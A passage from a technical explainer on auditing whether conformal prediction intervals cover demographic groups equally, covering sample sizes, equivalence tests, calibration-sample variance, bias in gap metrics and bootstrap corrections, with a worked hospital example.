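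These minimum detectable gaps come from the formula above rather than from Roy and colleagues' power table, which appears inconsistent. For 2,000 people per group, the table lists 26% power to detect a 5-point difference but a minimum detectable difference of 3.2 points. An audit that can reliably detect a 3.2-point difference should detect a 5-point difference even more often.

Roy and colleagues' results still illustrate why a large gap may be weakly established. They measured differences in error rates between groups and counted the diseases in which each attribute's gap was statistically significant. The gap for race averaged 27 points and was significant in 11 of the 16 diseases. The gap for food security averaged 19 points but was significant in all 16. Race had five groups, the smallest of which contained about nine patients with the disease, while food security had two large groups.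 The correlation between attributes' ranks by gap size and by number of significant results was 0.56, and it rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by its minimum detectable value.

Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian test for groups too small for bell-curve approximations, which they define as any count below 30. The counts here are the covered and missed people in each of the two groups, and group D has only 21 misses, so the test applies. It starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, updates this assumption with the observed counts, and simulates thousands of plausible values for the gap. The middle 95% of these values form an interval, which for the A–D gap is about 0.2 to 11.5 points, the same as Newcombe's.

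They also compared their test with a fixed rule that flags any gap above 10 points, using COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants. Across 20 random splits of the data, the fixed rule found a violation for one small group in roughly half of the splits, while their test found no significant violation in any of them. That consistency is useful, but it does not show that the group was treated equally, because the group may have been too small for the test to detect a violation.

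### Gap shown, parity shown or unresolved

A non-significant result from an ordinary test can mean either that coverage is equal or that there is too little data to detect a difference. Roy and colleagues' age groups differed by 11 points on average, and the difference was not significant for any disease. The minimum detectable difference was 33 points, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether the model works equally well at all ages. If auditors treated every non-significant gap as a pass, a vendor would be more likely to pass with a smaller audit.

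An auditor who has set a tolerance should instead choose between three verdicts:

- Gap shown: the whole confidence interval for the gap lies beyond the tolerance on one side.
- Parity within tolerance shown: the whole interval lies within the tolerance on both sides.
- Unresolved: the interval includes gaps within the tolerance and gaps beyond it.

With a tolerance of zero, an interval that excludes zero is enough to show a gap, but no amount of data can show parity.

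Showing parity requires an equivalence test, in which the auditor assumes that the gap is larger than the tolerance and needs evidence to reject that assumption. Singh and colleagues suggest reversing the usual hypotheses like this for internal audits, where a company wants to conclude that its model is fair. The usual method is two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With a tolerance of 5 points, one test must rule out a gap of +5 or more and the other a gap of −5 or less. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5, because a 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end.

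At the hospital, the 90% Newcombe interval for the A–B gap runs from 0.2 to 4.0 points, so the audit shows parity within 5 points. The interval excludes zero, so there is probably a small difference, but the auditor has already decided to tolerate a difference of that size. The 95% interval for the A–C gap runs from 0.9 to 7.5 points, which shows that a gap exists but not whether it exceeds 5 points. It is also unclear whether the A–D gap exceeds 5 points, and it could be more than 10.

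Equivalence tests need large samples too. If both groups have true coverage of 90%, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of showing parity is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / tolerance².

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% tests. The 1.28 replaces 0.84 because chance can push the measured gap towards either limit, so half of the 20% risk of failure applies to each. A tolerance of 5 points requires about 620 people per group, and a tolerance of 2 points about 3,850. With 150 patients in D, the hospital would have roughly a one-in-four chance of showing parity with A within 5 points, even if the two groups had identical coverage.

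These figures assume that the two groups have exactly equal coverage. If the true gap is 2 points and the tolerance is 5, about 1,340 people per group are needed, because the true gap is only 3 points from the nearer limit. If only under-coverage of one group matters, a single one-sided test is enough, and the number needed at a 5-point tolerance falls to about 450 per group when true coverage is equal.

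An "unresolved" verdict is most useful when it comes with the minimum detectable gap, which the hospital can use to estimate how much more data to collect. Until the hospital has that data, someone must decide whether to use the intervals for group D without a precise estimate of their coverage. A regulator could place that risk on the vendor by requiring proof of equal coverage before use, or on patients by allowing use until someone proves a gap.

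### Borrowing information from other groups

Sometimes the auditor cannot collect more data because the group is rare. Singh and colleagues leave open how audits of many small groups could reduce their sample sizes by sharing information across groups. One common approach is partial pooling, which moves each group's measured coverage towards the average of all groups. The estimates for small groups move the most because their data are least reliable.

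In a simple version, the pooled estimate for a group is

w × (its measured coverage) + (1 − w) × (the average coverage), where w = τ²/(τ² + SE²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true coverages. The auditor either estimates τ from the data or assumes a value for it. If true coverages differ a lot between groups, w is close to 1 and the estimates hardly move. Suppose τ is 2 percentage points, the average coverage is 90%, and the auditor calculates every standard error at 90% coverage.

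| Group | Measured coverage | Weight on own data (w) | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.0% | 0.91 | 90.9% |
| B | 89.0% | 0.82 | 89.2% |
| C | 87.1% | 0.67 | 88.1% |
| D | 86.0% | 0.40 | 88.4% |

C now has the lowest estimate, because its low coverage is based on more data. If the assumptions are right, pooling also makes the estimates more accurate. The typical error for a group of D's size falls from 2.4 points to 1.5.

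Pooling can hide a real gap. Suppose the intervals cover only 21 of 30 people in a very small group, or 70%. Under the same assumptions, w is 0.12 and the pooled estimate is 87.6%, so a measured shortfall of 20 points becomes 2.4. The estimate moves this much because the assumed τ implies that true coverages rarely differ from 90% by more than a few points, which would make most of the shortfall due to chance. That assumption may be wrong for the groups an audit is meant to protect, such as patients with a rare condition missing from the training data. Four groups are also too few to estimate τ well.

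A prior based on past results can have the same effect. In Ferrara and colleagues' Bayesian test, historical information can replace the assumption that all rates are equally plausible. If the history comes from a time when the group was well covered, it will pull a new estimate upwards after coverage has fallen.

Pooling towards similar groups is safer than pooling towards everyone. An estimate for older women could draw on older men and younger women, so that poor coverage among older people would lower the estimate instead of being hidden by the overall average. Even then, pooled estimates are better for choosing which groups to investigate next than for declaring parity. The auditor should print each group's raw counts and Wilson interval beside its pooled estimate, so that readers can see that 21 of 30 people were covered as well as the estimate of 87.6%.

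## How the calibration sample adds its own randomness

Even with unlimited audit data, an auditor would rarely find that a predictor's true coverage is exactly 90%. The hospital took its threshold of 3.44 days from 500 calibration patients. Another 500 patients from the same population might have given 3.30 or 3.58 days, and the intervals would then cover a different share of new patients. The confidence intervals in the previous section leave out this variation because they describe one fixed predictor.

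### The distribution of true coverage

True coverage varies between calibration samples in a way that does not depend on the model or the outcome, provided that the calibration people are independent draws from the population and no scores are tied. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof:

1. Let F(s) be the share of the population with scores at or below s. A predictor with threshold s covers exactly that share, so its true coverage is F(s).
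2. Replace each calibration score S with F(S), its position in the population on a scale from 0 to 1. The n positions are independent and uniformly distributed.
3. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. True coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers.
4. The k-th smallest number is at or below c exactly when at least k of the n numbers are. Each is at or below c with probability c, so the binomial distribution gives the answer.

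The k-th smallest of n uniform numbers has a beta distribution, here

Beta(⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, ⌊α(n + 1)⌋),

where the second pair of brackets means rounding down. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the expected coverage from the first section. If (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, its standard deviation is √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)).

At α = 0.1, the standard deviation of true coverage across calibration samples is 3.0 percentage points with 99 people and 0.95 points with 999. In nine out of ten samples of 99 people, true coverage lies between about 84.7% and 94.4%. With 999 people, the range is 88.4% to 91.5%. Mean coverage is 90%, but 46% of samples of 99 people produce a predictor that covers less than 90% of the population.

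*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proved the result in its binomial form. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) traces the idea to intervals that Wilks built from ordered observations in 1941. Vovk's paper also gives a simpler but looser bound. With 99 people in the calibration sample, this bound guarantees coverage of at least 77.7% in 95% of samples, while the exact figure is 84.7%.

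Tied scores can only push the distribution towards higher coverage. Dependence between calibration records, such as repeated admissions of one patient, is a bigger problem for an auditor because it makes true coverage vary more than the formula indicates.

### How many calibration people are enough

Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, used the beta distribution to calculate how many calibration people keep true coverage close to the nominal level. For a nominal level of 90%, the numbers are:

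| Largest acceptable deviation | With 90% probability | With 95% probability | With 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 90 | 128 | 227 |
| 1 point | 2,429 | 3,448 | 5,958 |
| 0.5 points | 9,733 | 13,821 | 23,875 |

A group with its own threshold needs this many calibration people from that group alone. Keeping the coverage gap between two such groups within 1 percentage point with 90% probability takes about 4,900 calibration people in each, because both thresholds vary from one calibration sample to another.

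A vendor with less data can choose a higher threshold to guard against an unlucky sample. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) describes a method that picks the lowest threshold for which true coverage reaches the target with a chosen probability. If a group has 99 calibration members, a vendor that wants to be 95% sure of covering at least 90% of the group would have to use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which would raise expected coverage to 95%. With 999 members, expected coverage would be only about 91.5%. Giving both groups the same assurance would therefore give the group with fewer calibration members about 3.5 points more expected coverage.

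### The number covered in a finite audit

An audit adds its own sampling error. Marques derives the combined distribution by adding one audited person at a time. Suppose there are 99 calibration scores and the threshold is the 90th. The first audited person is covered with probability 90/100, by the rank argument from the first section. If that person is covered, 91 of the 100 scores seen so far are at or below the threshold, so the second person is covered with probability 91/101. If the first person is missed, that probability is 90/101.

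Continuing in this way gives the probability of every possible number of covered people. These probabilities form a beta-binomial distribution, a binomial distribution whose probability of success is drawn from a beta distribution.

The first person's result affects the second's probability because it is evidence about whether the threshold is high or low. Across calibration samples, the coverage indicators of two audited people have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), or 1/101 here. The design effect for clustered records therefore applies, with everyone who shares the threshold as one cluster. For m audited people and expected coverage c, the variance of measured coverage is

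(c(1 − c)/m) × (1 + (m − 1)/(n + 2)).

At a nominal level of 90%, the standard deviations in percentage points are:

| Calibration people | 100 audited | 1,000 audited | Unlimited audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 999 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.95 |

With 99 calibration people, extending the audit beyond 1,000 people hardly reduces the variation. Only more calibration data would.

### Separate thresholds vary separately

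Under group-wise calibration, each group's true coverage follows the beta distribution, with n equal to the number of calibration members in that group. Two groups with 99 calibration members each both have expected coverage of 90%, but the gap between their true coverages has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.0, or 4.2 points. The gap exceeds 5 points in about a quarter of calibrations, even though the method treats the groups identically.

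Suppose that the hospital calibrates its four demographic groups separately, using 800 patients in the same proportions as the audit set:

| Group | Calibration patients | Expected coverage | Standard deviation | True coverage in nine calibrations out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 90.0% | 1.4 points | 87.7–92.2% |
| B | 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 86.4–93.3% |
| C | 90 | 90.1% | 3.1 points | 84.5–94.7% |
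| D | 30 | 90.3% | 5.2 points | 80.5–97.2% |

Group D has the same guarantee as group A, but an unlucky calibration sample can lower its coverage far more. If the hospital recalibrated every month with new patients, the month-to-month change in D's true coverage would have a standard deviation of 7.4 points, even if the patient population and the model stayed the same.

Methods that calibrate for many overlapping groups at once, instead of splitting the data, are also less accurate for small groups. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives a bound on a group's coverage error for one such method. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's share of the population, so it is five times as large for a group making up 4% of the population as for the whole population.

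### A pooled threshold moves all groups together

Under pooled calibration, one threshold error affects every group in the same direction. The size of the effect depends on how many of a group's scores lie close to the threshold. For a small error,

change in group coverage ≈ change in marginal coverage × f_g(t)/f(t),

where f_g(t) and f(t) are the densities of scores at the threshold t in the group and in the whole population.

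In the hospital's first example, which compares patients under 75 with those aged 75 and over, the threshold from 500 calibration patients has a standard deviation of about 0.14 days. A threshold of 3.30 days would cover 90.1% of the younger patients and 82.2% of the older ones, and a threshold of 3.58 days would cover 92.7% and 85.6%. The older patients' coverage changes more because a larger share of their errors lies near the threshold, but the gap between the groups stays between 7 and 8 percentage points.

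Calibrating each group separately with the same 500 patients, 100 of them older, would remove almost all of the expected gap. The actual gap would still vary, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and its average size, ignoring direction, would be 2.6 points. That is much better than a stable gap of 7.5 points. But if the pooled threshold had produced a gap of only 2 points, separate thresholds would have made it larger on average.

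A vendor should compare the coverage gap between groups under a pooled threshold with the variation that separate group thresholds would add. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, group-wise calibration widened the average gap within splits. This variation can help explain why, since the smallest group had 32 calibration members and the largest had 355.

### Rounding raises expected coverage in small groups

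Conformal prediction uses one of the ordered calibration scores as its threshold, rounding up when the calculated position isn't a whole number. For a group with 32 calibration members and a 90% target, the position is 0.9 × 33, or 29.7, so the threshold is the 30th smallest score and expected coverage is 30/33, or 90.9%. The excess over 90% does not shrink steadily as the group grows. Expected coverage is 18/19, or 94.7%, for a group with 18 members, but exactly 90% for a group with 19.

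*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* overstates how much rounding raises expected coverage for its smallest group. It reports an "effective coverage floor" of 93.0%, calculated as 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), but that formula is the upper bound on expected coverage. The exact formula in the same proof gives 90.9% for the smallest group and 90.2% for the largest, so rounding creates an expected difference of 0.7 points between them.

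The quantile level, which is the threshold's position divided by n, can also cause confusion. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) divides about 87 calibration samples into four groups of about 22, which raises the quantile level from 0.920 to 0.954. Expected coverage is the same position divided by n + 1, so it rises only from 80/88, or 90.9%, to 21/23, or 91.3%.

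Leaving out the correction does more harm than rounding. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (Boruah, 2026) tested group-wise calibration on 437 steel samples with and without the correction. Overall coverage averaged 92.1% with it and 86.5% without it. The uncorrected version fell short because the plain 90th percentile of about 22 scores is too low. An auditor who finds under-coverage in all the small groups should check whether the vendor's software uses the uncorrected percentile.

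### Judging the method or the predictor in use

The error bar should include variation from the calibration sample when the auditor is judging the method, but not when the auditor is judging the predictor in use. That predictor's threshold is already fixed, so the number covered has a binomial distribution, as Zwart explains.

Suppose that group D's threshold came from its 30 calibration patients and that the audit again finds 129 of 150 patients covered, or 86%. The Wilson interval of 79.5% to 90.7% is the right one for the predictor in use. An unlucky calibration sample may have caused the low coverage, but that doesn't justify widening the Wilson interval, because D's patients receive prediction intervals based on that threshold.

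To judge the method, the auditor should compare the measured coverage of 86% with what the beta-binomial distribution predicts. With 30 calibration patients and 150 audited patients, measured coverage has a mean of 90.3% and a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. A coverage of 86% is 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, so it is not evidence that the method or its software is faulty.

Even a sound method can produce intervals that cover too few people in a group. The remedy is to recalibrate with more data. Adding the 150 audited patients to D's calibration set would reduce the standard deviation of its true coverage from 5.2 to 2.2 points, but the hospital would then need new patients for the next audit.

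### Averages over many random splits

When researchers average coverage over many random splits of one dataset, the standard error of that average can be misleading. Romano and colleagues averaged over 40 splits, and *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* averaged over 100.

The usual calculation of the standard error of average coverage divides the standard deviation across splits by the square root of the number of splits. Hulsman's formula for the variance of average coverage does the same. This would be correct if each split used new people, but random splits of one dataset reuse the same people.

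Suppose a researcher has 200 people from a group and a fixed predictor that covers 172 of them, or 86%. The researcher measures coverage on 100 random halves of the data, and the results have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Dividing by the square root of the number of splits gives a standard error of 0.25 points. But the average over the splits only estimates the 86% that the researcher could have calculated directly from all 200 people, and that figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points as an estimate of the population's coverage. With 10,000 splits, the reported error would fall to 0.025 points, even though the researcher would know nothing more about the population.

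Boruah acknowledges that intervals calculated across 50 overlapping splits are too narrow if the splits are treated as independent. An earlier study of the 437 steel samples had found that a pooled threshold covered 75.8% of the quarter with the highest predicted strength, with a standard error of 1.5 points across splits. Boruah uses that standard error to check that the result from a second set of splits, 73.5%, is compatible. This is reasonable because both studies concern the same samples, but the standard error would be too small for steel in general. The quarter contains only about 109 samples, and the binomial formula gives a standard error of about 4 points for a group that size.

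Some averages over random splits cannot reveal a coverage problem. Random splitting makes the calibration and test people exchangeable, so if no scores are tied, marginal coverage averaged over all possible splits is exactly k/(n + 1), even if the dataset is unrepresentative. The same holds for each group under group-wise calibration when the group's number of calibration members is fixed. In Boruah's steel data, group-wise coverage averaged between 91.5% and 92.6% in the four groups, close to what rounding alone predicts. This result confirms that the software works, but it is not evidence that the groups will be covered equally in a new population.

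Group averages under pooled calibration are more informative because they depend on how the groups' scores differ. To estimate their error bars, a researcher can resample the original people with replacement to create a new dataset of the same size, then repeat all the splits on it. All copies of a person must stay on the same side of each split. The spread of the averages over many such datasets reflects the limited number of people. It is also useful to report the standard deviation across the original splits, without dividing by the square root of the number of splits, because it indicates how far a single fitted predictor's measured coverage may be from the average.

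## Why summary gaps come out too large when there are many groups

Suppose an auditor divides 1,800 patients into 12 groups of 150, and the intervals' true coverage is exactly 90% in every group, so the true max–min gap and CovGap are both zero. Each group's measured coverage still has a standard error of 2.45 points, so the lowest of the 12 will typically be near 86% and the highest near 94%. On average, the measured max–min gap would be about 8 points and the measured CovGap about 2 points.

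Each group's measured coverage is right on average because errors above and below the true value balance out, but these errors don't balance out in the summary metrics, where an error in either direction makes the groups look more different.

### How sampling noise inflates each metric

For CovGap, the reason is Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The absolute value is convex, so for a group with true coverage c and measured coverage ĉ,

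E|ĉ − 0.9| ≥ |c − 0.9|,

where E means the average over possible audit samples. The excess is largest when c is close to 90%. In a group of 150 with true coverage of 90%, the average absolute deviation is 2.0 points instead of zero. If true coverage is 86%, it is 4.2 points instead of 4.0, because chance rarely carries measured coverage to the other side of 90%.

The max–min gap is too large for a similar reason. Chance tends to push the highest measured coverage above that group's true coverage and the lowest below its group's true coverage. Braun and colleagues use this argument to show that the lowest of several measured coverages is too low on average. It also explains why, for intervals with perfect coverage, they measured a CovGap of 1.4 points and a coverage of 88.1% in the lowest cluster. Chance alone would produce about these values if their 1,500 test points fell into five equal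 clusters.

For the variance, the size of the bias has an exact formula. Write σ²(g) = c(g)(1 − c(g))/n(g) for the sampling variance of group g's measured coverage. If the groups do not overlap, so that their errors are independent, then

expected measured variance = true variance + (1/K) · Σ σ²(g).

Each measured coverage is the true coverage plus an error that averages zero. In the variance across groups, the products of true differences and errors average to zero, which leaves the true variance plus the variance of the errors. The squared errors sum to Σσ²(g) on average. Subtracting their mean from each error first reduces that sum by a fraction 1/K, and dividing by K − 1 then gives the last term, Σσ²(g)/K.

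### Attributes with more categories look less fair

Lum and colleagues tested six summary metrics by simulation: the difference between the highest and lowest group, the ratio between them, the largest absolute distance from the groups' mean, the average absolute distance from that mean, the variance, and the generalised entropy index, an inequality measure from economics that IBM's fairness software uses. They divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups and spaced the groups' true rates evenly between a lower limit and 90%. Over 1,000 simulations of each setting, all six metrics were too large on average, and the bias grew with the number of groups.

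The table shows how large the effect can be for coverage, using the same calculation. It assumes 5,000 people and true coverage of 90% in every group.

| Number of groups | People per group | Expected max–min gap | Expected CovGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 15 | 333 | 5.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 40 | 125 | 11.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 150 | 33 | 26 points | 4.2 points |

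Lum and colleagues give the example of a company that compares a text classifier's performance across 15 groups by author's age and 40 groups by language. Even if the model worked equally well for everyone, its performance would seem to vary more by language than by age. The company might then retrain the model to remove a disparity that does not exist, and make the model worse for everyone.

When group sizes differ, the number of groups doesn't reliably indicate how much too large a summary gap will be. If true coverage were 90% in every group, the standard deviation of measured coverage would be about 1.5 points across the hospital's four groups, the smallest of which has 150 patients. It would be about 1.3 points across eight groups of 500.

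*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* reports a gap of 13.5 points within splits, which the same bias inflated, and a gap of 5.6 points after averaging over the splits.

### Correcting the variance

Because the variance formula gives the size of the bias, an auditor can estimate the bias and subtract it:

corrected variance = measured variance − (1/K) · Σ ĉ(g)(1 − ĉ(g))/n(g).

Lum and colleagues trace this estimator to 1954 work by the statistician William Cochran. It later became common in meta-analysis, where researchers use it to estimate how much the true effect varies between studies. If the result is negative, they replace it with zero.

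For the hospital, the calculation in squared percentage points is:

| Group | Patients | Measured coverage | Sampling variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,400 | 91.0% | 0.34 |
| B | 1,000 | 89.0% | 0.98 |
| C | 450 | 87.1% | 2.50 |
| D | 150 | 86.0% | 8.03 |
| Average | | | 2.96 |

Subtracting 2.96 from the measured variance of 4.83 gives a corrected variance of 1.87. This lowers the standard deviation across groups, which is the square root of the variance, from 2.2 points to 1.4. Group D accounts for two thirds of the correction.

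The correction has two small biases. Replacing negative results with zero makes the estimate too large on average when true differences are small. The estimated sampling variance is also too low by a fraction 1/n(g), which matters for groups of 10 but not for groups of 150. Dividing by n(g) − 1 instead of n(g) removes this second bias.

### Why an ordinary bootstrap fails

The corrected standard deviation of 1.4 points also needs an error bar, which auditors commonly calculate with the bootstrap. The auditor draws with replacement from each group's audited members to create a new sample of the same size, then recalculates the metric. After many repeats, the middle 95% of the results form the error bar.

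The measured coverages already differ too much between groups because of sampling noise, and bootstrap resampling adds that noise a second time. At the hospital, the variance across groups in a bootstrap sample averages 4.83 + 2.96 = 7.79, or a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Subtracting the usual correction from this variance only brings the standard deviation back to about 2.2 points, its value before any correction.

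Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both rounds of noise. If c* is a group's coverage in a bootstrap sample, its total variance is the variance from resampling plus the variance of the original measurement:

Var(c*) = [c(1 − c)/n − c(1 − c)/n²] + c(1 − c)/n = 2c(1 − c)/n − c(1 − c)/n².

Their double-corrected estimator is calculated for each bootstrap sample as

variance of the c* values − (1/K) · Σ [2c*(1 − c*)/n − c*(1 − c*)/n²],

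with negative results again set to zero.

The test of the intervals used 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The groups either had 50 members each or ranged from 10 to 90 members. The true rates were either 80% in every group or spread evenly from 10% to 90%. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true variance in 1,000 runs.

| Group sizes | True rates | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
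|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the true rates are equal, the double-corrected intervals contain the true variance more than 95% of the time. The true variance is then zero, and setting negative results to zero makes it easy for an interval to include zero.

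These simulations concern rates such as accuracy, but their results carry over to coverage because it is also a binomial proportion. The main uncertainty is about small groups with no misses, because every bootstrap sample from such a group shows 100% coverage.

The choice of interval can change the conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult income data to predict who earned over $50,000 a year, then compared how often it identified high earners across five racial groups and eight age groups, the oldest of which made up only 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, which suggested clear disparities, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

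At the hospital, the double-corrected interval for the standard deviation runs from zero to about 4 points. It is wide because there are only four groups and group D's coverage is very uncertain.

### Comparing a metric with its value under equal coverage

No similarly simple correction exists for CovGap, worst-group coverage or the max–min gap. The auditor can instead simulate what each metric would be if coverage were equal:

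1. For each group, draw a number of covered people from a binomial distribution with the group's actual size and the overall measured coverage.
2. Calculate the metric from the simulated counts.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the average and the 95th percentile beside the measured value. For worst-group coverage, where low values are bad, report the 5th percentile.

If records are weighted or clustered, the auditor should use each group's effective sample size instead of its actual size. These steps suit an audit of the predictor in use. To judge a group-wise calibration method instead, the auditor should first draw each group's true coverage from its beta distribution.

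For the hospital, the results are:

| Metric | Measured | Average if coverage were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Max–min gap | 5.0 points | 3.1 points |
| Worst-group coverage | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| CovGap | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| WCovGap | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |

Chance alone would produce about half of the measured CovGap. If coverage were equal, roughly one audit in eight would still show a max–min gap of 5 points or more, so that gap is weak evidence of a difference. But a chi-squared test of equal coverage, which accounts for how precisely each group's coverage is known, gives a p-value of about 0.015, so coverage probably does differ between the hospital's groups. The max–min gap is a poor way to detect this difference because it depends heavily on D, the noisiest group.

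The simulation must use the actual group sizes. Assuming four groups of 1,000 would lower the expected max–min gap from 3.1 points to 2.0, making the measured gap look like stronger evidence of unequal coverage than it is.

Boruah applied this method to the worst-covered of four groups, defined by the model's predicted value. The shortfall is the method's overall coverage minus its coverage in the worst group, averaged over 50 splits.

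| Data and calibration | Measured shortfall | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|
| Steel strength, group-wise | 9.4 points | 6.1 points |
| Steel strength, pooled | 17.7 points | 6.5 points |
| House prices, pooled | 10.8 points | 1.0 point |

The steel data had only about 22 test samples per group, so chance accounts for most of the shortfall under group-wise calibration. The housing data had about 1,000 per group, and nearly all of its shortfall is real. If coverage were equal, the steel shortfall would exceed the 95th percentile of the simulated values in 5% of splits. It did so in 60% of splits under pooled calibration and 12% under group-wise calibration.

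Boruah simulates at each method's own overall coverage, not the nominal 90%, to separate uneven coverage across groups from error in overall coverage. One uncalibrated method covered only 77% of the steel samples. Its worst group's shortfall was 19.8 points larger than chance would explain when measured against 90%, but 6.5 points larger when measured against 77%. Most of the 19.8 points reflects under-coverage that affected every group. An auditor who simulates at the overall coverage should therefore also report how far that coverage is from the nominal level.

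Subtracting the simulated average gap from the measured gap gives a biased estimate of the true gap. Suppose two groups of 150 have true coverages of 95% and 85%. The measured gap correctly averages 10 points, because chance almost never reverses the order of the groups. A simulation in which both groups have 90% coverage gives an average gap of 2.8 points, and subtracting that would leave only 7.2. The simulated average is better for judging whether a gap is larger than chance would produce than for correcting its size. The variance correction avoids this problem because sampling noise adds the same amount to the variance however far apart the true coverages are.

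The same approach works for a classifier's labels. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) studied models that match images to text labels. They simulated the lowest coverage among all labels 10,000 times, assuming true coverage of 90% for each, and took the 2.5th percentile as a "finite-sample null floor". The floor was about 70% with 50 images per label and about 79% with 150.

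On a set of sketches of about 1,000 kinds of object, overall coverage was about 86%, but 10–12% of labels had measured coverage below the 70% floor. The overall shortfall cannot explain this, because a label with true coverage of 86% and 50 images would fall below 70% only about once in a thousand times. Coverage must therefore differ a great deal between labels. Sharma and Dutta use the share of labels below the floor to describe how widespread the problem is, not as an error probability for any one label. A label that measures above the floor may still be badly covered, since one with true coverage of 75% would usually measure above 70%.

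### When groups are too small for a correction

A corrected variance of zero does not show that coverage is equal. If six of the 12 groups of 150 had true coverage of 91.5% and the other six had 88.5%, the corrected variance would still be zero in about a quarter of audits. To show parity, the auditor needs an interval whose upper end is within the tolerance.

Dividing people by many attributes at once can leave too little data for any correction. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups from six attributes, including 9 ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities. An audit of 4,000 people would have fewer than two per group on average. In a group of one, measured coverage is either 0% or 100%, so even a predictor with 90% coverage for everyone would have an expected CovGap of 18 points across such groups. The variance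 correction would subtract nothing, because ĉ(1 − ĉ) is zero for each of them.

Auditors sometimes respond by leaving out groups below a minimum size. For example, Sharma and Dutta exclude labels with fewer than five images from their worst-label figure. Leaving out group D would make the hospital's data much less noisy and give a corrected standard deviation of 1.6 points, but that figure would contain no information about D's patients.

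Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a fairness metric should not improve just because someone drops data about a group, since that would reward organisations for knowing less about minorities. If an auditor leaves a group out of a summary metric, the main table should therefore still include it.

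## Certifying or flagging many groups at once

The gap between groups A and C has a p-value of about 0.02, but the auditor also compared A with B and D. If coverage were equal everywhere, each comparison would have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm in three comparisons could be almost 15%. With 40 independent comparisons, that chance would be 87%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With three comparisons, a p-value has to be below 0.0167, so the A–C gap is no longer statistically significant. But the result is close, and the standard two-proportion test gives a p-value of 0.010 instead, which is below the threshold. Newcombe's interval, widened for three comparisons, runs from 0.2 to 8.3 points and also excludes zero. An auditor who had not named the test in advance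 could therefore get either verdict by choosing the test.

### Certifying and flagging

An auditor with many groups may want to certify their coverage or flag the groups that fall short. Certifying means giving each group a lower bound on its coverage, with, say, a 95% probability that all the bounds hold at once. Flagging means listing the groups that appear to be under-covered, while limiting the expected share of listed groups that are not in fact under-covered.

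The worse error in certifying is a bound that is too high, because nurses would rely on it and nobody would have a reason to check the group again. A false flag usually leads only to a second check, which will often clear the group, and a stricter rule for flagging would miss more groups that are under-covered. An auditor can therefore tolerate a few false flags more easily than one false certificate. If a flag leads directly to a fine or to the withdrawal of the model, however, flags need the stricter guarantee too.

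### Lower bounds that hold for every group

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) provides methods for both tasks that need only predictions, outcomes and group labels from held-out data. It defines a group's disparity as the group's average on some measure minus a target. With the coverage indicator Z as the measure and 90% as the target, the disparity is d(g), the deviation from nominal coverage.

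Subtracting the same margin from every group's measured coverage can give some groups a much lower bound than their own data justify. The margin would be the amount by which the luckiest group's measured coverage typically exceeds its true coverage. At the hospital this is about 4.6 points, nearly all of it due to D, and group A's bound, for example, would fall to about 86%. With many tiny groups, the margin would be even larger and too erratic to estimate.

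Cherian and Candès therefore multiply each group's error by the square of its share of the data before finding the largest. Small groups then have little influence, and the bootstrap can reliably estimate the distribution of the maximum. But to get a bound on a group's coverage, the auditor has to divide by the squared share. Group D makes up 3.75% of the audit set and A makes up 60%, so the amount subtracted from D's coverage is 256 times the amount subtracted from A's, even though D's standard error is only about five times as large. The lower bound for D falls below zero, so it doesn't rule out any level of coverage.

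The solution is to rescale the errors. Write p(g) for group g's share of the audit set and SD(Z) for the standard deviation of Z over everyone in it. The scale for each group is

s(g) = max(p(g), p\*)^(3/2) × SD(Z),

where p\* is a cutoff that the auditor chooses. The full procedure is:

1. Calculate p(g), d(g) and s(g) for every group.
2. Draw a new sample of the same total size from the audit set, with replacement, and recalculate each group's share p′(g) and deviation d′(g).
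3. For each group, calculate p(g) · p′(g) · (d′(g) − d(g)) / s(g), and keep the largest value over all groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times. The critical value t is the 95th percentile of the values kept.
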